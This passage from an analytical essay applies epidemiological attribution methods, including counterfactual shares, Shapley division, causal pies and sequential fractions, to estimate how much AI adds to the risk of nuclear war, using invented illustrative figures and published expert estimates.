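Some of AI's contribution to nuclear risk may be equally hard to reverse. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. A state that built extra missiles because it feared AI-assisted tracking may well keep them after the tracking stops. Governments that see AI as a race may keep competing even if their original reasons disappear.

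In the example, the race adds six percentage points of risk. Suppose the best agreement the two rivals could realistically reach would lower the chance of war from 12% to 10.5%, a drop of 1.5 points, or a quarter of what the race adds. A court or a historian might care about the six points, but a foundation deciding whether to support the agreement should care about the 1.5.

Policies unrelated to AI can also remove some of the risk that AI adds. Popova and colleagues make a similar point about heart disease, where better physical fitness could prevent some of the same cases that a tobacco tax would. Likewise, a rule that gave leaders more time to check an alarm would help whether the alarm came from AI or from an older system.

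### Harms and benefits that partly cancel

The counterfactual share measures AI's net effect, so it can be small even when AI has large effects in opposite directions. In another hypothetical case, the chance of nuclear war would be 10% without AI. AI adds six percentage points by making missile submarines easier to find and removes four by making early warning more accurate. The chance with AI is therefore 12%, and AI's counterfactual share is 2 / 12, or about 17%.

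That figure understates how much AI has changed the risk, because a large increase and a large decrease partly cancel out. It could also mislead anyone choosing a policy. Removing all AI would lower the risk from 12% to 10%, but stopping only the submarine tracking and keeping the better warning systems would lower it to 6%, if the two effects are independent. The best achievable outcome may therefore include some AI.

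Smoking also has mixed effects. In the relative risks that Popova and colleagues used, current smokers had 0.57 times the risk of Parkinson's disease of people who had never smoked, but the harms of smoking far outweigh this benefit. It is less clear how AI's harms and benefits compare for nuclear war, because specialists disagree even on whether AI would make false alarms more of a problem.

If AI reduced the risk of nuclear war overall, its share would be negative. Webster interprets a small negative fraction as the proportion of cases that the factor prevents, but warns that large negative fractions are meaningless. The share cannot exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit because the actual risk in the denominator can be very small. If AI cut the chance of war from 12% to 3%, its share would be (3 − 12) / 3, or −300%. Dividing by 12% instead would show more clearly that AI had removed three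 quarters of the risk.

### When rivalry leads to both AI and war

Comparing futures that have an AI race with futures that don't can give a badly wrong estimate of AI's share of nuclear war risk if the same thing makes both the race and the war more likely. Rivalry is an obvious candidate, since hostile states have more reason both to compete over AI and to fight.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI race has no effect on the chance of nuclear war. Rivalry between states is intense in half of 1,000 possible futures and mild in the other half. States race in 80% of the futures with intense rivalry, where the chance of war is 10% whether or not they race. They race in 20% of the futures with mild rivalry, where the chance of war is 2%, again whether or not they race.

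| | AI race | No AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry | 40 wars in 400 futures | 10 wars in 100 futures |
| Mild rivalry | 2 wars in 100 futures | 8 wars in 400 futures |
| All futures | 42 wars in 500 futures (8.4%) | 18 wars in 500 futures (3.6%) |

War is more than twice as common in the futures with a race. The overall chance of war is 6%, because 60 of the 1,000 futures contain one. If someone took the 3.6% rate in futures without a race as the risk that would remain if the race were stopped, they would calculate AI's share as (6 − 3.6) / 6, or 40%. The true share is zero, because stopping the race would not prevent any of these wars.

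The mistake is to confuse two probabilities. P(war | no race) is the chance of war in futures where no race happens to occur. P(war | do(no race)) is the chance of war if someone stepped in and prevented the race, leaving the earlier rivalry as it was. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Webster uses it to define a causal version of the attributable fraction. For the example, his method amounts to this:

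P(war | do(no race)) = P(war | no race, intense rivalry) × P(intense rivalry) + P(war | no race, mild rivalry) × P(mild rivalry)

With the numbers above, this is 10% × 0.5 + 2% × 0.5 = 6%, the same as the actual risk. The ordinary conditional probability is lower, at 10% × 0.2 + 2% × 0.8 = 3.6%, because only a fifth of the futures without a race have intense rivalry.

Webster could adjust for education and socio-economic status because he had data on nearly 500,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, but his results are causal only if his assumptions about what influences what are correct. Nobody has comparable data on nuclear wars, so a forecaster has to make the adjustment by judgement. The wording of a question matters for the same reason. Someone who believed the figures above could correctly answer 8.4% when asked how likely nuclear war would be if there were an AI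 race, and still think that stopping the race would not reduce the risk.

A hidden common cause could also make AI look safer than it is. If rich and stable countries were the most likely to develop advanced AI and the least likely to go to war, simply comparing countries with and without advanced AI would understate the danger that AI adds.

An AI race may itself make rivalry worse, in which case holding rivalry fixed would remove part of the effect that the estimate is supposed to measure. The comparison should instead hold fixed the rivalry that existed before the race and let any later rivalry change. In practice, it is hard to say how much of the present hostility between the United States and China would exist without AI.

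### Wars that AI brings forward

Suppose a false alarm from an AI system starts a nuclear war in 2035, and that without AI a blockade would have started one in 2060. AI contributed to the 2035 war. But there would have been a nuclear war by 2100 with or without AI, so this case adds nothing to AI's counterfactual share of the risk over a period ending that year.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins drew attention to this problem in 1988 by distinguishing excess cases from etiologic, or causal, cases. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* defines an excess case as one that would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure, and a causal case as one in which the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did. Every excess case is also a causal case, but a causal case is not an excess case if the disease would have occurred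 later in the period anyway. The 2035 war is a causal case for AI. It is also an excess case if the period ends in 2050, but not if it ends in 2100.

*The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* warns that the number of excess cases can differ greatly from the number of cases a factor helped cause. In the main example, 12 of the 100 futures contain a nuclear war, and 6 of those wars are excess cases, meaning they would not have happened without AI. Suppose AI made 3 of the other wars happen sooner and played no part in the remaining 3. AI would then be a cause of 9 of the 12 wars, or three quarters, although its counterfactual share would still be half. These counts assume that AI never prevents a war. If it prevented 2, then 8 of the 12 wars would be excess cases, even though the net increase would still be only 6.

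Researchers usually cannot work out how many cases an exposure helped cause from overall rates alone. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen. If more workers there develop asthma, researchers can estimate the excess, but without strong biological assumptions they cannot tell whether the allergen also brought forward some cases that would have developed later in the study. According to the paper, standard methods generally underestimate the proportion of cases to which an exposure contributed, by an unknown amount.

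The counterfactual share can vary greatly with the length of the period. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.1% without AI and 0.2% with it. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one war is about 3.0% without AI and 5.8% with it, so AI's share is 49%. Over 1,000 years, the chances are about 63% and 86%, and AI's share falls to 27%. The share falls, even though AI still doubles the yearly risk, because war is likely over 1,000 years even without AI. In more of the cases where AI causes a war, one would have happened later in the period anyway.

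For most practical purposes the period will be a few decades, so this effect will be small unless the risk is very high. But a delay can matter even when it doesn't prevent a war. If a 2035 war came in 2060 instead, people would have 25 more years of life and 25 more years to reduce arsenals or settle the dispute. Health researchers can account for some of this by estimating years of life lost as well as cases, and an estimate for AI could include the expected number of years without a nuclear war.

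The wider count may also be the right one for assigning responsibility. If a company's software set off a war in 2035, arguing that a different war would have happened in 2060 would be a weak defence.

AI can also be used in a war without being either kind of cause. Leaders might decide to attack over a territorial claim and use AI only to choose targets faster, so the war would have begun on the same day without it. Such a war belongs in neither count, even if AI features prominently in the records. If the faster targeting led to more deaths, AI would have made the war more severe but no more likely.

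## Why the shares of interacting causes add up to more than the whole

In the example of the two rivals, the chance of nuclear war is 2% with neither an AI race nor a territorial dispute, 3% with only the race, 6% with only the dispute and 12% with both. This gave AI a share of 50% and the dispute a share of 75%. The shares total 125% because some of the risk exists only when both causes are present. Removing either cause eliminates that part of the risk, so it counts towards both shares.

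### The risk that needs both causes

The 12 percentage points divide into four parts.

| Part of the risk | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with neither cause | 2 | 2 |
| AI race alone | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| Territorial dispute alone | 6 − 2 | 4 |
| Interaction | 12 − 2 − 1 − 4 | 5 |

The interaction is the risk that the two causes create together beyond what each adds alone. AI and a territorial dispute plausibly interact, because most of the ways AI could lead to nuclear war also require a crisis. Leaders with ten minutes to check a warning are in less danger if they have nothing to fight over. But nobody has measured this interaction, and the 5 points are invented.

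Stopping the race removes 6 points, which are the 1 it adds alone and the 5 from the interaction. Settling the dispute removes 9, which are the 4 it adds alone and the same 5. These add up to 15 instead of 12 because the sum counts the interaction twice and leaves out the baseline. The two shares total more than 100% whenever the interaction is larger than the baseline.

Shares can overlap even when they total 100% or less. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, studied deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. They attributed 19.7% of the deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid (a stimulant made from areca nut) alone, 27.1% to the interaction between the two and 34.7% to neither. They calculated that ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths. By the same reasoning, ending smoking would prevent 46.8%. These two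 shares total 92.4%, but both include the 27.1% of deaths attributed to the interaction, so those deaths are counted twice.

Causes can interact even if AI has the same proportional effect everywhere. Suppose an AI race always multiplied the risk by 1.5. It would raise the risk from 2% to 3% without the dispute and from 6% to 9% with it. The race would add 1 point in the first case and 3 in the second, so the interaction would be 2 points. AI's share of the 9% risk would be a third and the dispute's two thirds. These shares total 100%, but they would still count the 2 interaction points twice and leave out the 2% baseline risk that exists without either cause. Describing AI as a multiplier of existing dangers assumes an interaction of this kind.

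### Causal pies

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman drew each set of conditions that together are enough to produce a disease as a pie, with each condition as a slice. The disease occurs when every slice of at least one pie is present. If a case depends on a single pie, removing any one slice prevents it.

The causes of the Taiwan war might be China's claim to the island, an American decision to defend it, the AI race, the false belief about submarines, and the forces kept ready to launch. If the war needed all five, each would have a counterfactual share of 100%, and the shares would total 500%. Levine observes that attributing a case like this to one cause rather than another is often arbitrary.

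In the 100 imagined futures, 12 contain a nuclear war. The simplest reading is that 2 of the wars need neither the race nor the dispute, 1 needs only the race, 4 need only the dispute and 5 need both. To sort cases this way, Lee and Wu have to assume that neither exposure ever prevents the disease and that nobody completes two sufficient sets of causes at the same moment. They admit these assumptions are hard to check.

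The same percentages would fit a world in which either cause alone would be enough to start one of the wars. Then 6 wars would need both causes, 3 would need only the dispute, none would need only the race and 2 would need neither. AI's counterfactual share would still be half, because stopping the race would still prevent 6 wars. The four probabilities determine how much risk disappears without AI, but not exactly how many wars need both causes.

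When shares add up to more than 100%, there can be more than one way to prevent the same harm. Popova and colleagues point out that when smoking, inactivity and too little fruit and vegetables combine to cause heart disease, people have a choice about how to prevent it. Similarly, either a treaty that stopped the race or a settlement of the dispute would remove the 5 points of interaction. Doing both would remove 10 points rather than 15, because those 5 points can be removed only once.

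Statistical adjustment doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, describe a study of two factors in childhood astrocytoma, a brain tumour: birthweight and how much processed lunch meat the mother ate. Even with each factor adjusted for the other, their shares were 55.8% and 52.1%, a total of almost 108%, although together they accounted for only 79.1% of cases. Adjustment can correct for a common cause, such as a rivalry that leads to both an AI race and war, but a case that needs two real causes still counts toward the share of each.

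### Shares that total too little, or only seem not to add up

If two causes can replace each other, their shares may total far less than the risk they create together. Suppose that either the race or the dispute alone would raise the chance of war from 2% to 10%, and both together would raise it to 12%. Removing only one would lower the risk by 2 points, or 17%, so the two shares would total 33%. Removing both would lower it by 10 points, or 83%. The interaction is −6 points.

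Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. Under the but-for test, something causes an event only if the event would not have happened without it, so neither shooter caused the death. AI developers could be in a similar position. If two companies offer a government equally unreliable warning software, the risk may not fall if one of them decides not to sell.

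Erren and Morfeld (2011) argue in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* that the shares for separate exposures can differ in total from their combined share, even when the exposures never occur together. In their example, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles the risk of a disease, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. A standard formula gives shares of 16.7% and 37.5%, which total 54.2%, but the share for both exposures together is only about 44.4%.

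The mismatch comes from the formula, not the exposures. If the disease affects 1% of unexposed people, a population of 1,000 will have 18 cases. Removing one exposure would prevent 2 of them (11.1%) and removing the other would prevent 6 (33.3%), so these shares do add up to 44.4%. The standard formula gives a different answer because it calculates each exposure's share as if everyone else were unexposed, so it divides by 12 or 16 cases instead of 18.

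An AI specialist could easily make the same error with nuclear war. The rivals have a territorial dispute, so the specialist should compare 12% with 6%. A specialist who ignored the dispute might compare 3% with 2% and conclude that AI accounts for a third of the risk.

### Adding or removing causes in order

One way to divide the joint risk is to imagine adding the causes one at a time.

| Order | Added by the AI race | Added by the dispute |
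|---|---|---|
| AI race first | 1 point (2% to 3%) | 9 points (3% to 12%) |
| Dispute first | 6 points (6% to 12%) | 4 points (2% to 6%) |
| Average | 3.5 points | 6.5 points |

Either order accounts for all 10 points above the baseline, but the whole interaction is counted under the cause that comes last. AI therefore contributes 1 point (8% of the total risk) if it comes first and 6 points (50%) if it comes last. The effect of order is reversed for removal, so removing AI first lowers the risk by 6 points, while removing it after the dispute has ended lowers the risk by only 1.

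Epidemiologists call the results sequential attributable fractions. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define one as the fall in disease from removing a risk factor when certain others are already gone, divided by the original amount of disease. For AI after the dispute has ended, this is:

(P(war without the dispute) − P(war without the dispute or the race)) / P(war) = (3 − 2) / 12 = 8%

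The epidemiologists Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced the method in 1995. In one of their examples, smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough cases, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. With smoking counted first, the sequential fraction for dust was the difference, 10.0%. That figure would help an official who expected smoking to disappear, but it could seriously understate how much reducing dust would help workers who still smoke.

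Ordering the causes by history doesn't settle AI's share. The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the AI race, so it would come first, much as Mason and Tu recommend entering factors from before birth ahead of those from childhood in health research. But "first" could mean that the dispute is added first, which gives AI 6 points, or removed first, which gives AI 1.

Removing one cause can also change another. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a better diet prevents some strokes directly and also lowers blood pressure, so a later blood pressure treatment has fewer strokes left to prevent. They warn that calculations usually ignore this change in blood pressure. The same problem would arise if stopping the AI race also eased the dispute.

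### The Shapley division

The average in the table's last row is the Shapley division. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, devised it to divide gains among cooperating players. Epidemiologists use the same calculation and call it the average attributable fraction. Here it assigns 3.5 points, or 29% of the total risk, to AI and 6.5 points, or 54%, to the dispute. The baseline makes up the other 17%.

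With two causes, this means splitting the interaction equally. AI gets its own 1 point plus half of the interaction's 5, and the dispute gets its own 4 plus the other half. With more causes the calculation quickly becomes long, because ten causes have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Ferguson and colleagues suggest averaging over at least 1,000 random orders.

Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, lists four properties that only this division has:

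- The parts add up to the whole.
- Causes that make the same difference in every combination get equal parts.
- A cause that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If two separate problems are treated as one, each cause gets the sum of what it would get in each.

These are reasonable requirements for a fair division, but they don't show that a joint effect actually divides this way, and no fact about the two rivals makes half of the interaction attributable to AI.

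### Weights for whole combinations

Lee and Wu give the interaction its own weight instead of splitting it between the causes. In the example, these causal-pie weights are 17% for the baseline, 8% for the AI race alone, 33% for the dispute alone and 42% for the two together. The weights add up to 100%, and the last is the share of the risk that needs both causes.

Lee and Wu applied the method to a global study of oesophageal cancer, in which the shares for smoking, alcohol, high body mass, a diet low in fruit and chewing tobacco totalled 115.8%. In their revised version, the five factors acting alone account for 41.9% of deaths, combinations of them for about a third, and other causes for 25.4%. The calculation needs extra assumptions, including that the factors multiply each other's effects and occur independently. Independence seems unlikely for AI and great-power rivalry, since rivalry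 is one reason states race to develop AI. Lee and Wu also don't settle how to divide a combination's share among its causes, so anyone who needs a single number for AI still has to choose a way to do this.

Reactor engineers have a similar problem, because serious accidents usually need several failures at once. A 2013 glossary from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of failures that would cause damage to the reactor core or a failure of the containment around it. One example is losing both outside power and the emergency diesel generators. The electric cooling pumps don't belong in that set, because they stop anyway without power. A minimal cut set is close to a causal pie. Engineers use these sets to calculate a measure of each failure's importance, according to *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page in a PTC software manual.

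Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that at least one complete minimal cut set includes a given failure, divided by the total probability of the accident. For the two rivals, it is 50% for the AI race and 75% for the dispute if no war has two complete sets of causes. If some wars did, AI's importance could exceed its counterfactual share, because it would include wars that another set would have caused anyway. If an accident always needed the same two failures, each would have an importance of 100%.

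Engineers can accept totals above 100% because they use the measure to decide which equipment needs special care, not to divide up blame. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) cautions that such definitions are "somewhat arbitrary" and that a group of components can matter even when none of its members does. Similarly, removing a single AI tool from a command system might change little if other tools could cause the same mistake, while removing all of them might change a lot.

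Engineers also ask how much the risk would rise without an existing protection. In a report for the NRC, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) distinguished a feature's importance for reducing risk further from its importance for keeping risk at its present level. A working hotline between two governments has no share of nuclear risk, because it isn't a cause of war. The risk might still rise sharply if the hotline failed, but no division of the present 12% among its causes would show this.

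The next table compares the methods.

| Method | AI race | Dispute | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual share (removed first) | 50% | 75% | How much would the risk fall if only this cause went away? |
| Sequential fraction (removed last) | 8% | 33% | How much would the risk fall if the other cause had already gone? |
| Shapley division | 29% | 54% | How can the causes split their joint effect under the four fairness rules? |
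| Causal-pie weights | 8% alone | 33% alone | How much of the risk needs one cause, both (42%) or neither (17%)? |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 50% | 75% | How often is this cause part of a complete set of causes? |

### The debate over Shapley values

Most of the debate over Shapley values and plain counterfactuals comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members usually ask how much credit a donor or organisation deserves for a benefit, but the arguments apply equally to harm.

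Sempere favours Shapley values for cases that involve several people. In one of his examples, someone kills a person and someone else brings the victim back to life. If the rescuer would always step in, the killer's counterfactual harm is zero and the rescuer's counterfactual benefit is a whole life. Sempere quotes a comment by Ozzie Gooen that the two could repeat this a hundred times and ask for credit each time. The Shapley division gives the killer half a life of harm and the rescuer half a life of benefit, which cancel out. Counterfactual credit would present the same problem if one government kept starting nuclear crises that another always defused.

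Parfit argued against judging an act by its equal share of what a group achieves. In one case, a rescuer can help three others save a hundred miners or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If she leaves, a fifth person will take her place with the miners. An equal share would give her credit for 25 lives if she stayed and 10 if she left, although leaving saves ten more people in total. Sempere finds that the Shapley division correctly gives her more credit for leaving. With his inputs, she gets credit for 26 lives if she stays and 28 if she leaves.

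But Shapley values can also lead to bad decisions, as Toby Ord pointed out in a comment that Sempere quotes. Suppose that two donors must each give $1,000 to a project worth 15 units of good, and one of them has already paid. The other can complete the project or spend the money on something worth 10 units. Completing the project does more good, but a simple Shapley calculation credits the second donor with only 7.5 of the 15 units, so the alternative looks better. Ord suggested using Shapley values only for decisions that are still open and treating commitments already made as part of the background.

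Sempere replies that this would reward people for committing early to manipulate others. He has a point about donors or governments that react to one another. But for most people who work on AI, a decades-old territorial dispute is nearly fixed. With the dispute in place, removing the race would lower the risk by 6 points, not 3.5.

David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends Shapley values with the example of three successful COVID-19 vaccines. Each seems to have had little counterfactual value, because the other two would have existed without it. Even before the results were known, if each team had an independent 50% chance of success, any particular team had only a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5% across the three teams, although the chance of at least one vaccine was 87.5%. Manheim argues that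 judging each project this way could lead funders to reject all three.

A commenter on the post replied that 12.5% is the correct figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead, and gave a case in which Shapley values lead to waste. Suppose that a success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. The expected net benefit is 2 units if one or two teams try, but only 1 if all three do. In a group of three, each team has a positive Shapley value of a third of a unit, so all three might go ahead. Counterfactually, however, the third team adds only 1 unit of expected benefit and costs 2. Another commenter answered that real teams would also compare the project with other uses of their money, which is true but doesn't make the third attempt worthwhile.

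Counterfactuals therefore seem better for predicting what one decision would change, as long as they account for how others would respond. Shapley values are more useful when several parties have to agree on how to divide credit, blame or costs.

### The division depends on the list of causes

Sempere concedes that Shapley values change when people group the parties differently. If one organisation splits into two and both are still necessary, the two together get more credit than the original did. Causes can be divided in the same way. The dispute could count as two causes, one state's claim to the territory and another's promise to defend it. If the dispute is dangerous only when both are present, none of the probabilities change, but the interaction is now split among three causes instead of two. AI's share falls from 3.5 points to 2.67, which is its own 1 point plus a third of the interaction's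 5.

| Causes on the list | AI's Shapley points | Shapley share | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI race; dispute | 3.5 | 29% | 50% |
| AI race; claim to the territory; promise to defend it | 2.67 | 22% | 50% |
| One state's AI programme; the other's AI programme; dispute | 4.33 | 36% | 50% |
| AI race; dispute; nuclear weapons | 2.17 | 18% | 50% |

The third row splits the race into two programmes that are dangerous only together, and adds up their shares. The last row includes nuclear weapons as a cause. Without them the risk would be zero, so their counterfactual share is 100%, and the three counterfactual shares total 225%. Including them also reduces every other cause's Shapley points, because none of those causes can lead to nuclear war without them.

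This objection is serious because someone who wanted AI to look less important could divide the political causes more finely, and someone who wanted the opposite could list each AI programme separately. Sempere considers fixing a standard list of agents, but notes that it is often unclear what counts as an agent. It is even less clear for causes such as mistrust or geography. Regrouping the other causes doesn't change AI's counterfactual share, but that share does depend on what counts as AI and on the comparison world.

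The Shapley division also needs more information than AI's counterfactual share, which requires only two probabilities, the actual one and the one without AI. The Shapley division requires a probability for every combination of causes, which means four for two causes and 1,024 for ten. Many of these would describe worlds that nobody has seen. A related difficulty arises when researchers use Shapley values to explain the predictions of machine learning models. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that fixing the mathematical problems with this use requires further causal reasoning.

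### An average that predicts no particular policy

Another objection is that the Shapley figure of 3.5 points doesn't match the effect of any policy. Stopping the race would remove 6 points if the dispute continues and 1 point if it has been settled. Mason and Tu quote a similar criticism, that average attributable fractions assume the complete elimination of one risk factor while the others stay the same.

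Levine goes further and agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that dividing causation among factors that act together is meaningless. That is right if the aim is to discover how much of a joint effect really belongs to AI. But people sometimes have to divide responsibility anyway, and Erren and Morfeld recommend average fractions for that purpose. Suppose AI companies and the two governments agreed to pay for the damage that the race and the dispute might cause. Charging each side for all the risk that would disappear without its contribution would collect payment for 15 points of risk when only 10 had been added. The Shapley division would collect the right amount, provided that everyone accepted the list of causes.

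The average can also be a correct forecast in one special case, when the dispute is equally likely to have ended or to be continuing by the time someone stops the AI race. Stopping the race would reduce the risk by 6 points if the dispute continues and by 1 point if it has ended, so the expected reduction is 3.5 points. For a dispute as persistent as the one over Taiwan, a much lower chance of settlement seems reasonable. At 10%, the expected reduction would be 5.5 points, much closer to AI's counterfactual effect than to its Shapley value.

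## Great-power war as the link between AI and nuclear war

The example of the two rivals went straight from an AI race to nuclear war. In many of the routes described earlier, a conventional war would probably come first. AI makes a great-power war more likely, the war may turn nuclear, and the nuclear war may permanently damage humanity's prospects. Separating these steps shows where AI adds to the risk. It may also make the estimate easier, since people have studied the causes of great-power war for much longer than AI.

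### The chain as a formula

If GPW stands for a great-power war during some period, and "nuclear" for a nuclear catastrophe in the same period, then:

P(nuclear) = P(GPW) × P(nuclear | GPW) + P(no GPW) × P(nuclear | no GPW)

The first term covers nuclear catastrophes that come with a great-power war. The second covers all the others, such as a nuclear war between India and Pakistan if Pakistan doesn't count as a great power. The figures below are invented.

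| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a great-power war | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of nuclear catastrophe if there is one | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of nuclear catastrophe if there isn't | 1% | 1% |
| Total chance of nuclear catastrophe | 4.8% | 8.2% |

Without AI, the total is 20% × 20% + 80% × 1% = 4.8%. With AI, it is 30% × 25% + 70% × 1% = 8.2%. AI's share is (8.2 − 4.8) / 8.2, or 41%.

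AI adds 3.4 percentage points by making war more likely and by making a war more likely to turn nuclear. How much each change contributes depends on which comes first in the calculation, as it did with the race and the dispute.

| Order of the changes | From a higher chance of war | From a higher chance that war turns nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war changes first | 1.9 points (4.8% to 6.7%) | 1.5 points (6.7% to 8.2%) |
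| Chance of turning nuclear changes first | 2.4 points (5.8% to 8.2%) | 1.0 point (4.8% to 5.8%) |

The half-point difference is the interaction, 10 extra points of war risk multiplied by 5 extra points of risk that a war turns nuclear. The larger figure in each column is the relevant one for choosing a policy in the world with AI. An agreement that stopped AI from making war more likely would lower the risk of nuclear war by 2.4 points. A ban on AI in nuclear command would lower it by 1.5 points if it brought the chance of a war turning nuclear back to 20%. Doing both would lower it by 3.4 points, which is less than the 3.9-point sum of the separate reductions.

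### Which wars belong in which term

If a false alarm led Russia and the United States to launch nuclear weapons at each other, the exchange would be a great-power war even with no earlier fighting. The formula would still give the right total, but its first term would no longer describe only wars that lead to nuclear use. It is clearer to count a great-power war under GPW only if the fighting starts before anyone uses a nuclear weapon, which puts the false alarm in the second term.

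The example used 1% for the second term both with and without AI, which assumes that AI has no effect on false alarms in peacetime. If AI raised that figure to 2%, the total risk would be 8.9% and AI's share 46%. If better warning systems lowered it to 0.5%, AI's share would be 39%. Most of AI's effect on nuclear risk can therefore come through great-power war, but some can come through other routes.

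### AI's share is part of war's share

Great-power war has a counterfactual share too. Without any such war, the chance of nuclear catastrophe in the example would be 1%, so war's share is (8.2 − 1) / 8.2, or 88%. Adding AI's 41% gives 129%. AI's share is already included in war's, because AI affects nuclear risk only through war. Of the 7.2 percentage points attributable to war, 3.4 are also attributable to AI.

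If AI affects nuclear risk only through great-power war, its share of that risk cannot be larger than the share that arises through such wars.

An analyst who adjusts for great-power war could miss most of AI's effect on nuclear risk. Among futures that contain such a war, the chance of nuclear catastrophe is 25% with AI and 20% without, which suggests that AI accounts for only a fifth of the risk. That comparison leaves out the risk AI adds by causing wars. The analyst should hold fixed the rivalry that existed before the AI race, but not the war, which comes after the race begins.

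### From nuclear war to lasting catastrophe

The last step multiplies the result by the chance that a nuclear catastrophe does permanent damage. If this chance is 2% with or without AI, the existential risk is about 0.10% without AI and 0.16% with it, and AI's share is still 41%. But if AI raised this chance from 2% to 3%, its share would rise to 61%.

AI could plausibly make a nuclear war more destructive as well as more likely, if fear of AI-assisted tracking leads states to build more warheads. In his 2024 talk, Ord said he had not rated the existential risk from nuclear war higher partly because there was no known scientific pathway from present arsenals to extinction. He now expected arsenals to grow, perhaps a long way. AI could also reduce the harm from a nuclear war, for example by helping survivors grow food or restore power. Nobody seems to have estimated either effect.

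### How much existential risk runs through great-power war

Ord guessed that great-power war accounts for a tenth of existential risk, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is more than a hundred times his estimate for all natural risks combined, which he told Wiblin and colleagues was about 1 in 10,000 per century.

Very little of war's contribution to existential risk can come from nuclear war, because Ord puts the total risk of nuclear existential catastrophe at only 0.1 percentage points. Even if every such catastrophe came from a great-power war, nuclear war would account for only 6% of war's contribution. If the true nuclear risk were three times his figure, the share would be 18%. The rest has to come through other dangers, mainly AI and engineered pandemics. By Ord's numbers, the chain from AI through war to nuclear weapons is a minor source of existential risk, though it could still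 be a major source of wars that kill tens of millions of people.

In *Great power conflict*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next hundred years at around 0.01%, a tenth of Ord's estimate. He guesses that about half of that risk comes from escalation in a major conflict. If he is right and AI adds to the risk only through such conflicts, AI's share of nuclear existential risk is at most about half.

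Clare models war as a risk factor by splitting its effects into five routes: conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and weapons not yet invented. If each added about 0.005%, the total would be 0.025%, or one in 4,000. A statistical model that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to battle deaths since 1816 gives a much higher number. It implies that any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of growing large enough to cause extinction, or about 1.5% over a century with fifty wars. Clare thinks this is too high, because an extinction-level war would have to be more than a hundred times larger than the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then.

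His final estimate of the chance of lasting damage from war this century is 0.05% to 2%. The top of that range is close to Ord's figure, but 80,000 Hours counts only catastrophes that a war causes directly. Ord's figure also includes indirect effects, such as a breakdown in cooperation that leads someone to release a dangerous AI system by mistake.

Clare puts the first step in the chain, a great-power war before 2050, at about one in three. He starts from the record of the past 500 years, which contains about two such wars per century. If the risk were a constant 2% a year, there would be only a 20% chance of going 80 years without one, as the world has since 1945. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that great-power wars have become rarer.

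AI is one of Clare's reasons for concern. Two states can often settle a dispute with a bargain that reflects their relative strength. But if one state expects AI to make it much stronger, the other has reason to fear that its rival will demand better terms later, and may prefer to fight while it still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Clare doesn't say what his one-in-three estimate would be without AI, so AI's share of it is unknown.

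### Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram

In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew the chain as a diagram. Arrows lead from AI that existed or was in development to relations between states, and from there to several dangers. The arrows to nuclear and biological risk are labelled great-power war. Those to unaligned AI and to the diversion of money and attention from other problems are labelled as an AI arms race. In the diagram, cyberattacks contribute to these dangers only by worsening relations between states.

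The diagram has no numbers. The paper tentatively ranks AI's effect on relations between states as especially important for research because those relations bear on five of the six sources of existential risk it considers. It acknowledges that counting arrows is a weak method, since one strong effect may matter more than five slight ones. It says that adding estimates would be valuable but "both challenging and speculative".

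In the diagram, AI affects nuclear risk only through great-power war, apart from general effects such as diverted attention. The diagram therefore doesn't separately represent a false alarm in peacetime, which is the second term of the formula. It also has no arrow from war back to AI, although it does show that today's AI could make later AI more dangerous by starting a race.

### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

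The most detailed recent modeling concerns an earlier step. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) built two models to examine whether civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts make great-power war more likely as AI advances.

The first, Model A, is event-centred. It follows a single smaller war through the steps by which it could grow:

Great-power wars = smaller wars × chance that great powers join on opposing sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance that de-escalation works)

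They write the result as a probability given a smaller war, but it includes how often smaller wars occur, so it makes more sense as a rate.

Model B is system-centred. It multiplies the usual frequency of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and then by an "instability effect" that represents how much smaller wars worsen relations in general (1 means no change). Many small wars could raise this multiplier even if each is unlikely to escalate.

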